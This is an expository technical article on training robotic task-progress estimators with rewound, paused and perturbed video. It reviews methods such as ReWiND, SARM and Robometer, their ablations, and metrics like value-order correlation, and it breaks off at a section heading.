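# Training progress estimators on failed, rewound and perturbed trajectories

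## What a progress estimator learns from successful demonstrations alone

A progress estimator is a model that observes an agent carrying out a task and outputs how much of the task is done, from 0 (not started) to 1 (complete). The agent is usually a robot arm on video, and the task is usually given as a short instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Robotics researchers want such models mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a policy (the program that picks the robot's actions) improves by trial and error. If the only signal is success at the end of an attempt, the policy gets no feedback along the way. A progress estimator can provide that feedback because the change in its score from one moment to the next can serve as a reward.

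The easiest training data to obtain for a progress estimator are recordings of people doing the task properly, typically by steering the robot with hand controllers. Nobody has to annotate them, because the fraction of time elapsed can serve as the progress label. Five seconds into a good ten-second demonstration, for example, the task is about half done. The drawback is that good demonstrations contain almost no mistakes, while a robot that is still learning makes them constantly.

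### Inputs, output and training loss

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts progress estimators by their inputs and outputs. Some take a single image, some take the video so far, and some compare two images. The goal can be a sentence, a picture of the finished state or a whole demonstration. The output can be a score, a signed change, a ranking or a program that computes the reward. The most common output is a single score for the current state. An estimator that runs while the robot is moving can use only the frames recorded so far.

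Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train an estimator of this kind. Write $o_{1:t}$ for the frames up to time $t$, $z$ for the instruction and $R(o_{1:t}, z)$ for the score. For a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the core of the training loss is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 .$$

The target $t/T$ is the timestep label. (ReWiND's loss also has a term that pushes the score to zero when video and instruction do not match.)

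Squared error has a known best answer, which is the average label over all the training inputs that look alike:

$$R^*(o_{1:t}, z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,t/T \mid o_{1:t}, z\,\right].$$

This average is somewhat wrong even on successful video. Suppose a demonstrator spends two of the ten seconds holding the gripper still to line it up with the cup. The labels rise by 0.2 during that pause, so the estimator is trained to count standing still as progress. Zhang and colleagues criticize time-based labels for the same reason in their survey, noting that real progress tends to jump when a subgoal is achieved and to level off during waiting or careful alignment.

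A bigger problem is that the average exists only for inputs that resemble something in the training set. If no training video shows a cup slipping out of the gripper, the loss doesn't constrain the score for a slipping cup. The network will still output a score, which depends on whichever pattern it happened to learn from the successes.

### The elapsed-time shortcut

In expert-only data, which contains only successful demonstrations, progress rises with time in every video. A model can therefore fit the labels well by counting frames and ignoring the scene. The fit is perfect if all the demonstrations have the same length. If lengths vary, a frame counter's best prediction at frame $t$ is the average of $t/T$ over the training videos with at least $t$ frames, where $T$ is the length of each video in frames.

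de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, used exactly this counter as a baseline. They tested five networks on three sets of videos of people: short clips of 24 activities, people making breakfast, and gallbladder surgery. They also trained the same networks with every frame replaced by random noise. A network with memory that sees only noise can still count, and the recurrent networks duly reached the frame-counting baseline. With real video, most networks did no better than that. On the breakfast videos they did as well or better on noise. Only on the surgery videos did real frames help, and there two of the recurrent networks beat frame counting by a small margin.

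The networks given real video mostly overfitted to it, so the experiment does not show that they learned to count frames, only that counting frames was enough to match or beat them. They could also use the picture when it was informative. On an artificial dataset that de Boer and colleagues built, of progress bars filling at varying speeds, every network beat the frame counter, whose average error was 12.9 percentage points. Robot demonstrations, with a fixed camera and the same few objects, probably resemble the progress bars more than the breakfast videos do. But a visual cue learned from successes can also mislead. In every successful video, an arm next to the shelf means that the task is nearly done, so an estimator that relies on the arm will give the same high score when the gripper is empty.

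ReWiND offers more direct evidence from robots. Its network is a transformer, which needs explicit position tags to represent the order of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues tag only the first frame because, they argue, a network with tags on every frame can read progress off the tags instead of the images. Tagging every frame raised the rank correlation between score and time on unseen successful demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation between the scores and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.71. The differences are modest and come from simulated tasks, but they are what we would expect if the network relied on the tags.

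Models never trained on timestep labels can have the same bias. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, to estimate percentage completion for each frame of robot videos. When the frames came in order, the estimates rose steadily whether the attempt was good or bad. When the researchers shuffled all frames but the first, the estimates no longer rose steadily, and those for failed attempts differed from those for successes. The researchers guess that such models learn this bias from ordinary training video, in which frames always come in order.

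Removing the model's access to history would prevent it from counting frames, but an estimator for long tasks needs that history. For example, a robot that has to place three identical cups sees nearly the same image before each grasp, so the estimator can only tell from the history how many cups are already on the shelf.

### What the score should do when something goes wrong

A progress estimator's score should fall during a setback, when the agent undoes work. It should stay flat during a stall, when the task does not advance, and rise again during recovery, when the agent redoes the lost work.

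Suppose a robot is told to put a cup on a shelf. Its progress estimator was trained on demonstrations that all took ten seconds, and it learned only to count elapsed time. The robot drops the cup once and finishes in sixteen seconds.

| Time | What happens | Right progress | Frame counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | The gripper reaches the cup, grasps it and lifts it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 4–5 s | The cup slips and lands back on the table | 0.4 down to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
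| 5–8 s | The gripper hovers over the cup | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 8–10 s | The gripper grasps and lifts the cup again | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 10–16 s | The arm carries the cup to the shelf | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1.0 |

The counter is accurate for the first four seconds. It then rewards the policy for dropping the cup and for hovering. It reaches its maximum just after the cup leaves the table for the second time, so it gives no reward for the rest of the task.

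Researchers broadly agree on these directions but not on the numbers, such as how far the score should fall. In the table, it returns to 0.2 because the cup is back where it was at two seconds. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) constructs labels that fall during a mistake no faster than they were rising before it, so a one-second drop would lower the score by only 0.1 here. Neither number makes much sense if the cup shatters.

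Failed attempts at recovery are harder still to score. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), whose *RoboValue* benchmark covers 35 two-armed manipulation tasks, expect the score to rise while the robot tries to correct its error, even if the correction fails, and to fall once the failure is visible. Their rule counts the approach itself as progress, as in the first two seconds of the table. One could reasonably object that a robot that reaches for the cup again and misses has achieved nothing, so its score should have stayed flat throughout.

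Since the exact values are partly a matter of convention, most tests of an estimator ask about order and direction instead.

### Measures, and what value-order correlation misses

The most common measure is value-order correlation, or VOC, which Ma and colleagues introduced. It is the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the time order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank-corr}\big((v_1, \dots, v_T),\,(1, \dots, T)\big).$$

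The metric runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 1 means that each frame scored higher than all earlier ones. Researchers normally compute it on successful videos, where later frames are closer to the goal. It is popular because it requires no labels and no robot.

VOC cannot test whether an estimator detects setbacks. Suppose an attempt advances and then loses ground, so that the true progress at five evenly spaced moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2. This sequence is symmetric in time, so its correlation with time is zero. An estimator that outputs the true progress therefore scores 0, while one that only tracks elapsed time scores 1. Requiring low scores on bad attempts would not fix the measure, because an estimator that outputs random numbers also averages about 0.

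The cup example shows that the problem persists even when the attempt succeeds. With one sample every two seconds, the right progress column has a rank correlation with time of about 0.89, while the frame counter has one of about 0.96. Anyone choosing between estimators by VOC on demonstrations that include a fumble would pick the counter.

On clean successful videos, a good estimator and a clock both score close to 1, so the score doesn't distinguish them. For their Cycle-VOC measure, Liu and colleagues play a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. They compute the rank correlation with rising progress in the forward half and with falling progress in the backward half, then average the two. A perfect estimator scores 1, while a pure clock scores 0 because it gets 1 on the forward half and −1 on the backward half.

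The benchmark included TOPReward, which asks an off-the-shelf vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as its progress score. The larger version got 0.94 on VOC and 0.25 on Cycle-VOC. If it did about as well on the forward half of Cycle-VOC as on VOC, its result on the backward half must have been near −0.43. That means its progress scores tended to keep rising while the video showed the robot's work being undone, even though the benchmark had removed the written timestamps from the video input. Robometer, whose training includes reversed video, had a lower VOC of 0.86 but a much higher Cycle-VOC of 0.89.

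Reversed playback is still an artificial test, and a model that does well on it may still misjudge real mistakes. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded demonstrations on four real-robot tasks in which the operator sometimes fumbled and retried. They checked whether each model assigned a higher value to the state before the mistake than to the state where the retry began. Robometer scored 0.994 on VOC over the clean successes but 0.086 on this comparison, where 1 is perfect. It scored much higher, 0.828, at rating the state after the recovery above the state where the retry began. This pattern resembles that of a clock, which tracks only elapsed time and would score 0 on the first comparison and 1 on the second. The other two existing methods in the test showed the same pattern less strongly. The test set has only 20 held-out recordings per task, but the gap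 between 0.994 and 0.086 is too large for a few more recordings to close.

Two further measures use failed attempts directly. Both work on rollouts, a rollout being one recorded attempt by a policy, successful or not.

Rollout ranking is the rank correlation between the estimator's scores and the true order of failed, partial and successful rollouts of the same task. Some researchers use Spearman's ρ, which correlates the ranks, and others use Kendall's τ, which is based on the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues train a policy from scratch on each of 17 simulated tasks, collect failures, near-successes and successes from different points in its training, and check whether the average scores follow that order. With three categories and no ties, ρ for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring categories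 in a correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

A version of their estimator trained without reversed video had a rank correlation with time of 1.00 on its training demonstrations but scored only 0.56 on rollout ranking. This roughly shows how expert-only training performs, but slightly overstates it, because this version was also trained on mismatched videos labeled zero. An estimator that tracked only elapsed time could rank rollouts worse than chance. Many experiments end a rollout as soon as the task succeeds and let failures run to the time limit, so the failures are longer and would get higher scores.

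The success–failure gap is the average score of successful rollouts minus the average score of failed ones on the same task. It measures how far apart the scores are, which ranking does not. An estimator that scores every rollout between 0.50 and 0.52 can rank them perfectly and still give a policy very little signal to learn from. Papers define the gap differently, so their numbers are not always comparable. ReWiND averages two differences, from failure to near-success and from near-success to success. The near-success term cancels, which leaves half the gap as defined here. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) computes the gap over matched pairs of successful and failing actions instead of whole rollouts. It also reports the two averages separately, which is useful because the gap can widen even when successes score lower, if the scores of failures fall further.

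Neither ranking nor the gap measures how an estimator's output changes during a rollout. An estimator can do well on both by detecting a cup on a shelf in the last frame, and still miss the moment when the cup fell.

### Where negatives come from

The remedy is to add negatives, which are training examples where the correct progress is low, flat or falling. Negatives from different sources vary in how hard they are to obtain and how closely they resemble the failures of a learning robot.

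The easiest way to get negative examples is to edit successful video. One can play a stretch backwards with falling progress labels, cut the video off before the end, or pair it with the wrong instruction. The edit determines the labels, so the method works on any existing dataset. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that synthetic failures have to stay physically plausible, or a model may learn to detect the editing.

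Perturbing the robot's actions, usually in a simulator, avoids part of that problem. Adding noise to the actions in a successful demonstration makes the robot miss or knock something over, and the resulting failure at least follows the simulator's physics. Labels can come from the simulator, which tracks the position of every object.

Recordings also provide examples of real mistakes if someone marks them, but these are rare when a skilled operator is in control. The parcel-handling half of the dataset that Wang and colleagues released has 1,953 demonstrations and only 18 marked errors, which cover 461 frames, fewer than one in a thousand of the frames assigned to a task stage. The other half, on medicine bottles, has 400 marked errors in 1,203 episodes, partly because in 244 of those episodes a policy was in control and a person stepped in when it went wrong.

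Failed attempts by policies are the closest match to the data an estimator will be used on, and every training run produces many of them, but they don't come with a progress value for each frame. A comparison loss doesn't need these values because it uses only which of two attempts does the task better. However, it leaves largely undetermined how the score should change during a failed attempt. The right change depends on the kind of failure, which a failure label alone doesn't specify. *Robometer* (2026) distinguishes irreversible failures such as drops and spills, where the score should fall sharply, from attempts that stall, oscillate or stop too early, where it should level off.

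## Training on reversed video segments

The easiest way to give an estimator examples of lost progress is to play successful demonstrations backwards. Reversed video of a gripper picking up a cup shows the cup going down to the table and the gripper letting go, which looks much like a robot undoing its own grasp. The reversed frames need no new labels, because each already has one from the forward video. Zhang and colleagues built their ReWiND estimator around this edit, which they call video rewind, and several later estimators use some version of it.

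### How ReWiND builds a rewound clip

Take a successful demonstration with frames $o_1, \dots, o_T$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a random split frame $i$.
2. Pick a random number of frames $k$ to rewind.
3. Keep frames $1$ to $i$, append frames $i-1, i-2, \dots, i-k$, and discard everything after frame $i$.
4. Label the forward part with $t/T$ as usual, and label the $t$-th appended frame $(i-t)/T$.

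The loss on such a clip is

$$L_{\text{rewind}} = \sum_{t=1}^{i}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(R([o_{1:i},\, o_{i-1:i-t}], z) - \frac{i-t}{T}\right)^2 .$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss, cut off at frame $i$. In the second sum, the input is the whole clip up to that point, including the forward part, so the estimator has to lower a score it has just raised. The full training objective adds this loss to the ordinary one.

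With $T=10$, $i=6$ and $k=3$, the clip has nine frames:

| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of the demonstration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Frame counter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues cut each video down to 16 frames and rewind it with a probability of 80%. In one of every ten rewound videos, only the last three frames run backwards, so progress nearly reaches completion and then falls to a final label of 13/16, or about 0.81. They include these clips to help with rollouts that come close to success. They chose these rates in small early experiments and did not tune them much.

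### Which shortcuts rewinding removes

Frame counting works poorly once the training data include rewound clips. Suppose that four in five clips matched the one in the table and the rest ran forward to the end. At position 9, the correct progress value would be 0.3 for the rewound clips and 0.9 for the others. A frame counter's best guess would be their weighted average, 0.42, which is 0.12 too high for the rewound clips and 0.48 too low for the others. An estimator that uses the image can predict the correct value for both kinds of clip.

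Rewinding is much less effective against visual shortcuts. Each frame keeps its label when it is replayed. In the table, for example, frame 4 is labeled 0.4 in both the forward and rewound parts of the clip. An estimator that judges only the current image therefore fits rewound clips as well as forward ones. Rewinding also doesn't correct the estimator from the previous section that gives a high score whenever the arm is next to the shelf. It only reorders existing frames, so the training data still lacks the image that would correct this error, which shows the arm next to the shelf and the cup still on the table.

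Some incentive to count frames also remains. Six of the nine labels in the table agree with the frame counter, and nearly all do when $k$ is small. So it still matters that ReWiND's network gets a positional embedding on the first frame only. Zhang and colleagues keep that one embedding because the network needs some information about frame order to distinguish pulling from pushing.

The version with a tag on every frame also trained on rewound clips but ranked rollouts less well, so rewinding alone evidently doesn't stop a network from inferring progress from the tags. A single tag makes counting frames harder, though not impossible. In ReWiND's transformer, each frame can draw only on itself and earlier frames. If frame $t$ gives them all equal weight, the tag contributes a fraction $1/t$ of the average, and the network could still work out $t$ from that fraction.

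### What ReWiND's ablation shows

To measure the effect of rewinding, Zhang and colleagues trained the estimator with and without it. They used Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does short tabletop tasks such as pressing a button. The training data consisted of five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings. They tested the estimator on 17 other Meta-World tasks that look similar but require new motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it. Each test task had two failed, two nearly successful and two successful rollouts, for a total of 102.

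The table compares the full estimator with versions that each lack one component and with the version that tags every frame. The second and third columns give the rank correlation between score and time on successful demonstrations. The reward gap is half the success–failure gap.

| Version | Training demonstrations | Unseen demonstrations | Rollout ranking | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimator | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
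| No rewinding | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| No paraphrased instructions | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| No Open-X data | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Position tag on every frame | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Without rewinding, the rollout ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.56, or from a total of 14 to 9.5 over the 17 tasks. Nine tasks going from a perfect order to one with two neighbouring categories swapped would produce this drop, but it could also come from fewer tasks with worse errors. The effect is large, although the researchers report only one figure per version, with no margin of error.

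The version trained without rewinding was probably relying on visual details of its training videos that didn't carry over to new tasks. On successful video, its predictions had a correlation with time of 1.00 for the training demonstrations but only 0.69 for new tasks, which is worse than the full estimator. Frame counting doesn't fit these results very well, because it would produce a perfect correlation on any demonstration. Rewinding shows the network the same images in more varied sequences, and this seems to have helped it generalize.

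The result for paraphrased instructions also suggests that some of the benefit of rewinding may come from more varied training data rather than from examples of lost work. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five to ten alternative wordings for each task. These wordings contain no information about failure, yet removing them reduced rollout ranking to 0.62, nearly as low as removing rewinding did. The totals for the two versions are 10.5 and 9.5, a difference of two swaps.

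Zhang and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, between their estimator trained without rewinding and a fine-tuned version of LIV, a reward model that scores single images. The two performed about equally well, with LIV getting 0.47 on rollout ranking and 0.26 on the reward gap. They infer that rewinding helps the network use information from the sequence. If so, the full estimator does more than judge the current image. This is weak evidence, though, because LIV differs from ReWiND in many other ways.

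Meta-World is also a favourable benchmark for testing rewinding, because most of its objects are rigid things like doors, drawers, buttons and blocks, which a robot can push back to where they were. A reversed video of a door opening, for example, is fairly realistic footage of a door closing. The benchmark doesn't include spills or breakages, which would look unrealistic in reverse.

### Longer tasks and real failures

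In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used rewinding for two longer tasks on real robots: folding a T-shirt and unloading a dish rack. Their estimator predicts the current stage of the task, such as flattening or folding, and then the progress within that stage. Annotators marked where each stage starts and ends in the demonstrations, and each stage covers a fixed range of progress values based on its average share of the total time. A fully flattened shirt therefore gets the same label no matter how long the flattening took.

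This estimator takes the first frame of the episode and eight recent frames, one second apart. Chen and colleagues append up to four earlier frames in reverse order. This simulates a short setback, whereas a ReWiND clip can run back almost to the start of the demonstration. Annotators had marked serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, but the researchers excluded those recordings from training. The rewound frames were therefore the estimator's main source of examples of lost progress.

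For each task, the test set had 12 successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed rollouts, which the researchers sorted into the same three classes using only the estimator's scores. A rollout counted as successful if its final score was above 0.8 and its average score over the last third was above 0.6. They separated partial successes from failures at the median of the unsuccessful rollouts' average scores.

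Across both tasks, the full estimator classified 23 of 24 failures correctly, compared with 17 without rewinding. It also classified more partial successes correctly (20 compared with 16), but slightly fewer successes (22 compared with 24). The researchers describe the version without rewinding as overly optimistic, which matches these numbers. The differences amount to only a few rollouts, and the median rule can turn one mistake into two, since a failure that scores too high can push a partial success below the median. Still, these failures came from policies running on real robots, so the test is closer to actual use than ReWiND's simulated one.

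Rewinding hardly changed the error on held-out demonstrations, which went from 0.008 to 0.009 on shirts and stayed at 0.013 on dishes. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues had found that rewinding helped on successful video too. The results most likely differ because Chen and colleagues tested on new recordings of the tasks they had trained on, while Zhang and colleagues tested on new tasks.

On the shirts, better labels for the forward video mattered at least as much as rewinding. Chen and colleagues also trained a ReWiND model on their data, using rewinding but labels based on elapsed time. It classified 27 of the 36 shirt rollouts correctly, while SARM classified 30 correctly without rewinding and 35 with it. On the dishes, where task length varies less, the ReWiND model classified 28 correctly, and SARM classified 27 correctly without rewinding and 30 with it.

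Training on rewound video still leaves some errors, as one failed shirt-folding rollout shows. The robot had almost finished folding when it crumpled the shirt and then put the heap in the corner where folded shirts go. The ReWiND model gave this "fake finish" a high score, while SARM's estimates stayed reasonable. In every demonstration, a shirt in the corner means the task is done, and reversing the video does not change that.

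*WEVO* (2026) uses a SARM-type estimator to score generated video of robots that move around and handle objects. It allows up to eight rewound frames and adds real failures to the training data. The label for each failure rises to the stage that the robot reached, then drops to zero at the moment an annotator marked as the failure. Rewinding can't produce this sudden drop, because a rewound label falls exactly as fast as it rose.

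This uniform speed is a limitation, since a robot can lose in half a second the progress it made in ten. *WARP-RM* (2026) addresses this by speeding up and slowing down different parts of a demonstration and adjusting the labels to match. Its estimator outputs a rate of progress instead of a level. A rate of 1 is the average pace of the demonstrations, and a negative rate means the robot is losing progress.

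### Rewound clips in comparisons

A rewound clip can also be the worse clip in a comparison pair. *Robometer* combines progress labels with a comparison loss, and it builds some of its pairs from a single successful demonstration. It picks three moments $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$. The better clip runs forward from $t_1$ to $t_3$. The worse clip either runs forward from $t_1$ to $t_3$ and then rewinds to $t_2$, or runs backward from $t_3$ to $t_1$. The model predicts which clip does the task better. It predicts progress only for the clip that comes first, and if that is the rewound one, the labels fall during the backward part. Both clips have eight frames, so the model can't identify the better one by length.

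An ablation removed each of Robometer's three sources of pairs in turn and evaluated the results on two test sets. The first contained 976 recordings from three universities, all in scenes absent from the training data. The second was LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks that the model had not trained on. "Ranking" refers to Kendall's τ, and "gap" refers to the success–failure gap.

| Pairs removed | Ranking, new recordings | Gap, new recordings | Ranking, LIBERO-90 | Gap, LIBERO-90 |
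|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.320 | 0.919 | 0.455 |
| Right task and wrong task | 0.560 | 0.260 | 0.903 | 0.362 |
| Better and worse attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 | 0.890 | 0.413 |
| Forward and rewound clips | 0.480 | 0.150 | 0.815 | 0.241 |

Removing the rewound clips hurt performance the most on every measure, surprisingly even more than removing the pairs that contained real failed attempts. This doesn't mean that a rewound clip is a better negative than a real failure, because the rewound clips may have provided more variety. Any of the roughly one million training trajectories can supply one, but only some of the datasets contain better and worse attempts at the same task.

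Without rewinding, the correlation with time on successful video also fell, from 0.945 to 0.860 on the new recordings and from 0.976 to 0.818 on LIBERO-90. This matches the ReWiND result and supports the idea that rewinding helps with unfamiliar tasks and scenes in general.

### Reversals in the middle of a video

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes out its reasoning about a video before giving a progress score. In simulation, they create failures by disturbing the robot's actions. They can't re-run a real recording with different actions, so for real video they reverse the order of some frames.

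ReWiND ends the clip after the reversed part, but SOLE-R1 overwrites frames in the middle. For a reversal point $q$ and a window of $w$ frames, it replaces frames $q$ to $q+w-1$ with frames $q-w+1$ to $q$ in reverse order. Each frame keeps its original label, which in SOLE-R1 is $(t-1)/(T-1)$ for frame $t$ of $T$, so that the video starts at exactly 0. With ten frames, $q=6$ and $w=3$, the edited video shows frames 1 to 6, then 5 and 4, then 9 and 10.

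This has the advantage that the task continues after the setback. If one applies the formula literally, though, the video cuts from frame 4 to frame 9 and the label jumps from 0.33 to 0.89, so the edit simulates the loss of work but skips most of the recovery. Schroeder and colleagues also vary the number and length of the reversals and sometimes nest one inside another.

A separate vision-language model writes the reasoning in the training data. Given the frames and the correct progress value, it describes what changed and whether this brought the robot closer to the goal. Because the progress value already determines the direction, the explanation will get the direction right even when the motion is physically impossible, but its reasons may be useless for real failures.

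### Failures that do not look like success in reverse

The main objection to rewinding is that many failures look nothing like a success in reverse. Reversed video of a robot approaching an object or opening a drawer looks much like a robot backing away or pushing the drawer shut. But reversed video of someone pouring water into a glass shows the water rising from the glass into the jug, which doesn't resemble any real failure, such as water spilling over the table.

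Zhang and colleagues respond to part of this in a footnote. They accept that random rewinding can produce physically implausible sequences, but argue that the estimator's scores for these should not affect reinforcement learning because such sequences won't occur when the estimator is in use. Policies trained on ReWiND's rewards improved in simulation and on real robot arms, so the implausible clips did not ruin the reward in those experiments.

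Nobody needs an accurate score for water that flows upwards, but the same network also scores real video, and the implausible clips influence which cues it learns. In the pouring example, the labels always rise when water flows down and fall when it flows up. A network could fit these labels by tracking the direction of the flow, and it would then reward a robot for pouring water next to the glass.

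The footnote also doesn't cover failures that rewinding leaves out. How serious this is depends on how the scene looks after the failure. If the robot drops a cup from a height of 30 centimetres, the cup lands in about a quarter of a second, while in a rewound video the gripper would lower it gently and then let go. An estimator that takes one frame per second, as SARM does, will usually miss the fall. But if the cup lands upright, the scene looks much as it did before the grasp, and the training data contain many such images with low labels, so the estimator can get the score right even though it has never processed a real drop.

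Whether played forwards or backwards, the demonstrations contain no images similar to a broken cup, a puddle on the table or a cup that has rolled out of reach. The loss doesn't constrain the score in these cases, so adding more rewound clips won't reliably help. Other sources of negative examples should therefore matter most for tasks with liquids, food or fragile objects.

Half of the 70 failed attempts in *Robometer*'s failure-detection test are irreversible. The model was trained on real failures as well as rewound clips, so we can't tell from its test results how much rewinding contributes. Its stated limitations include failures that are rare, subtle or specific to one task, and problems such as an unstable grasp, which a camera can't detect until something visibly goes wrong.

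### Detecting backward playback instead of lost work

A second objection is that the network might learn to recognize reversed video. Besides impossible physics, rewound clips contain at least two clues. The motion reverses instantly at the split frame and retraces its path exactly, and the appended frames are copies of earlier ones. If the video is rewound after it has been cut down to a few frames, these copies are exact, and a network can correctly lower its score by finding the matching frame and repeating that frame's score. A real robot that undoes its work never returns to precisely the same image.

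Robometer's pairs are especially vulnerable to this shortcut. When the worse clip is the better one in reverse, both contain the same frames, so a model can choose correctly just by recognizing the direction of playback.

An estimator that relied on such cues would overlook real setbacks, which run forward in time and so lack those cues. It might also penalize harmless movements that resemble reversed video, such as an arm backing away from an object to approach it from a better angle.

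The ablations above are some evidence that the estimators learned more than how to recognize reversed playback. SARM and Robometer both did better on real failures when trained with rewinding, and those test videos all played forwards, so recognizing reversed playback would not have helped. But the gains don't show that the estimators learned to recognize lost work. Training with rewinding could also have made them rely less on elapsed time and more on the image. An estimator that scores each image reasonably well will give most failed attempts a low final score, and so rank them correctly, even if its score does not fall after a small mistake.

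Two of Robometer's results from the previous section are more worrying. It scored 0.89 on Cycle-VOC, which uses reversed video, but only 0.086 at detecting lost work in Qin and colleagues' recordings of real fumbles. We would expect these scores from a model that recognizes backward playback but not lost work.

A more innocent explanation, however, is that Robometer works with eight frames at a time, and a fumble may change the image much less than several seconds of reversed video do. Separating the two explanations would require running the fumble test with larger fumbles or on a version of Robometer trained without rewinding.

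A more direct test would be to film an operator undoing part of a task, such as by moving a cup from the shelf back to the table. The estimator's scores for this video could then be compared with its scores for a reversed video of the cup being put on the shelf. Both videos show the same loss of progress, but only one is played backwards. If the score falls only in the reversed video, the estimator is relying on the direction of playback.

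Another option is to remove the direction of playback from the training data. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) shuffles all the frames of an expert clip except the first and trains a vision-language model to put them back in order. The training reward is the rank correlation between the predicted order and the true one. Because the frames are shuffled, the model cannot rely on elapsed time or backward motion. However, the images all come from successful demonstrations, so the model can still learn the same misleading visual cues, such as treating any shirt in the corner as folded.

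## Stalls, cut-off videos and mismatched instructions

Reversed video shows progress being undone, but a robot can also get stuck, stop too early, do the wrong task or do the right steps in the wrong order. Researchers create negative training examples for each of these mistakes by editing successful recordings.

### Pauses and held frames

Timestep labels keep rising when a demonstrator pauses. If the demonstrator spends as much time paused as working, half of the total reward is given for standing still.

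One correction is to add pauses with the right label. Take frame $i$ of a successful demonstration, hold it for $m$ extra steps, and keep the label at $i/T$ until the video moves on. The held steps add this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{hold}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(R([o_{1:i},\, \underbrace{o_i, \dots, o_i}_{j}], z) - \frac{i}{T}\right)^2 .$$

With $T=5$, $i=2$ and $m=3$, the edited clip looks like this:

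| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of the demonstration | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Label | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Frame counter | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A network can't fit both this clip and the original by counting frames, because position 5 is labeled 0.4 in one and 1.0 in the other. The task also resumes in this clip, so the estimator has to continue from 0.4 after the pause.

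Adding held frames doesn't correct the labels of pauses already in the demonstrations. Suppose a share $q$ of the pauses in the training data are natural, with rising labels, and the rest are artificial. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds, its best score after $j$ still frames is $(i + qj)/T$, so it still rewards pauses at a fraction $q$ of the old rate. If it can distinguish them, which is easy when the artificial ones are exact copies of one frame, it may still reward real pauses in full.

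It therefore makes sense to remove natural pauses first. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trims inactivity from the ends of recordings and uses a version of one large dataset without its idle frames. The end of a recording matters because operators often keep filming after the task is done, which gives the finished state a label below 1. *Robometer* sampled ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended. But some waiting is part of the task, such as holding a jug over a glass while it fills, and cutting it would remove real progress.

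Nie and colleagues also train on held frames. Their model takes the first frame, an optional goal image and the five most recent frames, which are a quarter of a second apart during pretraining. For a given frame of a demonstration, they build three histories that end on that frame. The first runs forward, the second repeats the frame throughout, and the third plays later frames backwards. All three keep the frame's ordinary progress label, so holding the frame for about a second does not change its label. A separate output of the model classifies the trend as rising, stable or falling.

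Real stalls are often much longer and busier than this. In one recording that Nie and colleagues annotated, a fork stays on the table for 26 seconds while the robot tries again and again to grasp it. The arm moves the whole time, so a frozen frame looks nothing like it. Nie and colleagues therefore add a loss for stalls that annotators marked in real recordings:

$$\ell_{\text{stall}}(t) = \max\left(|p_t - \bar{p}_a| - 0.02,\ 0\right)^2 .$$

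Here $p_t$ is the score during the stall and $\bar{p}_a$ is the model's own score for a reference frame at the start of the stall. If the reference score is 0.40, scores from 0.38 to 0.42 give zero loss, while a score of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.0064. This requires knowing only that the robot stopped making progress, not how much it had made. For failed attempts that never get any further, the loss penalizes only scores above the reference.

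It is unclear how much any of this helps. In their controlled comparisons, Nie and colleagues switched off the trend output and its repeated frames for every version, so the effect of these is unknown. They switched the loss for real stalls on and off together with the losses for setbacks, so its separate effect is also unknown. They describe one other estimator that repeats frames, from *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It ranked first on a new benchmark of 800 imperfect recordings with human labels for each frame, but it is also built on a video-prediction model instead of the usual vision-language model, so its lead is weak evidence that repeating frames helps. The main support for repeating frames is still the argument about labels.

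### Cutting a video short

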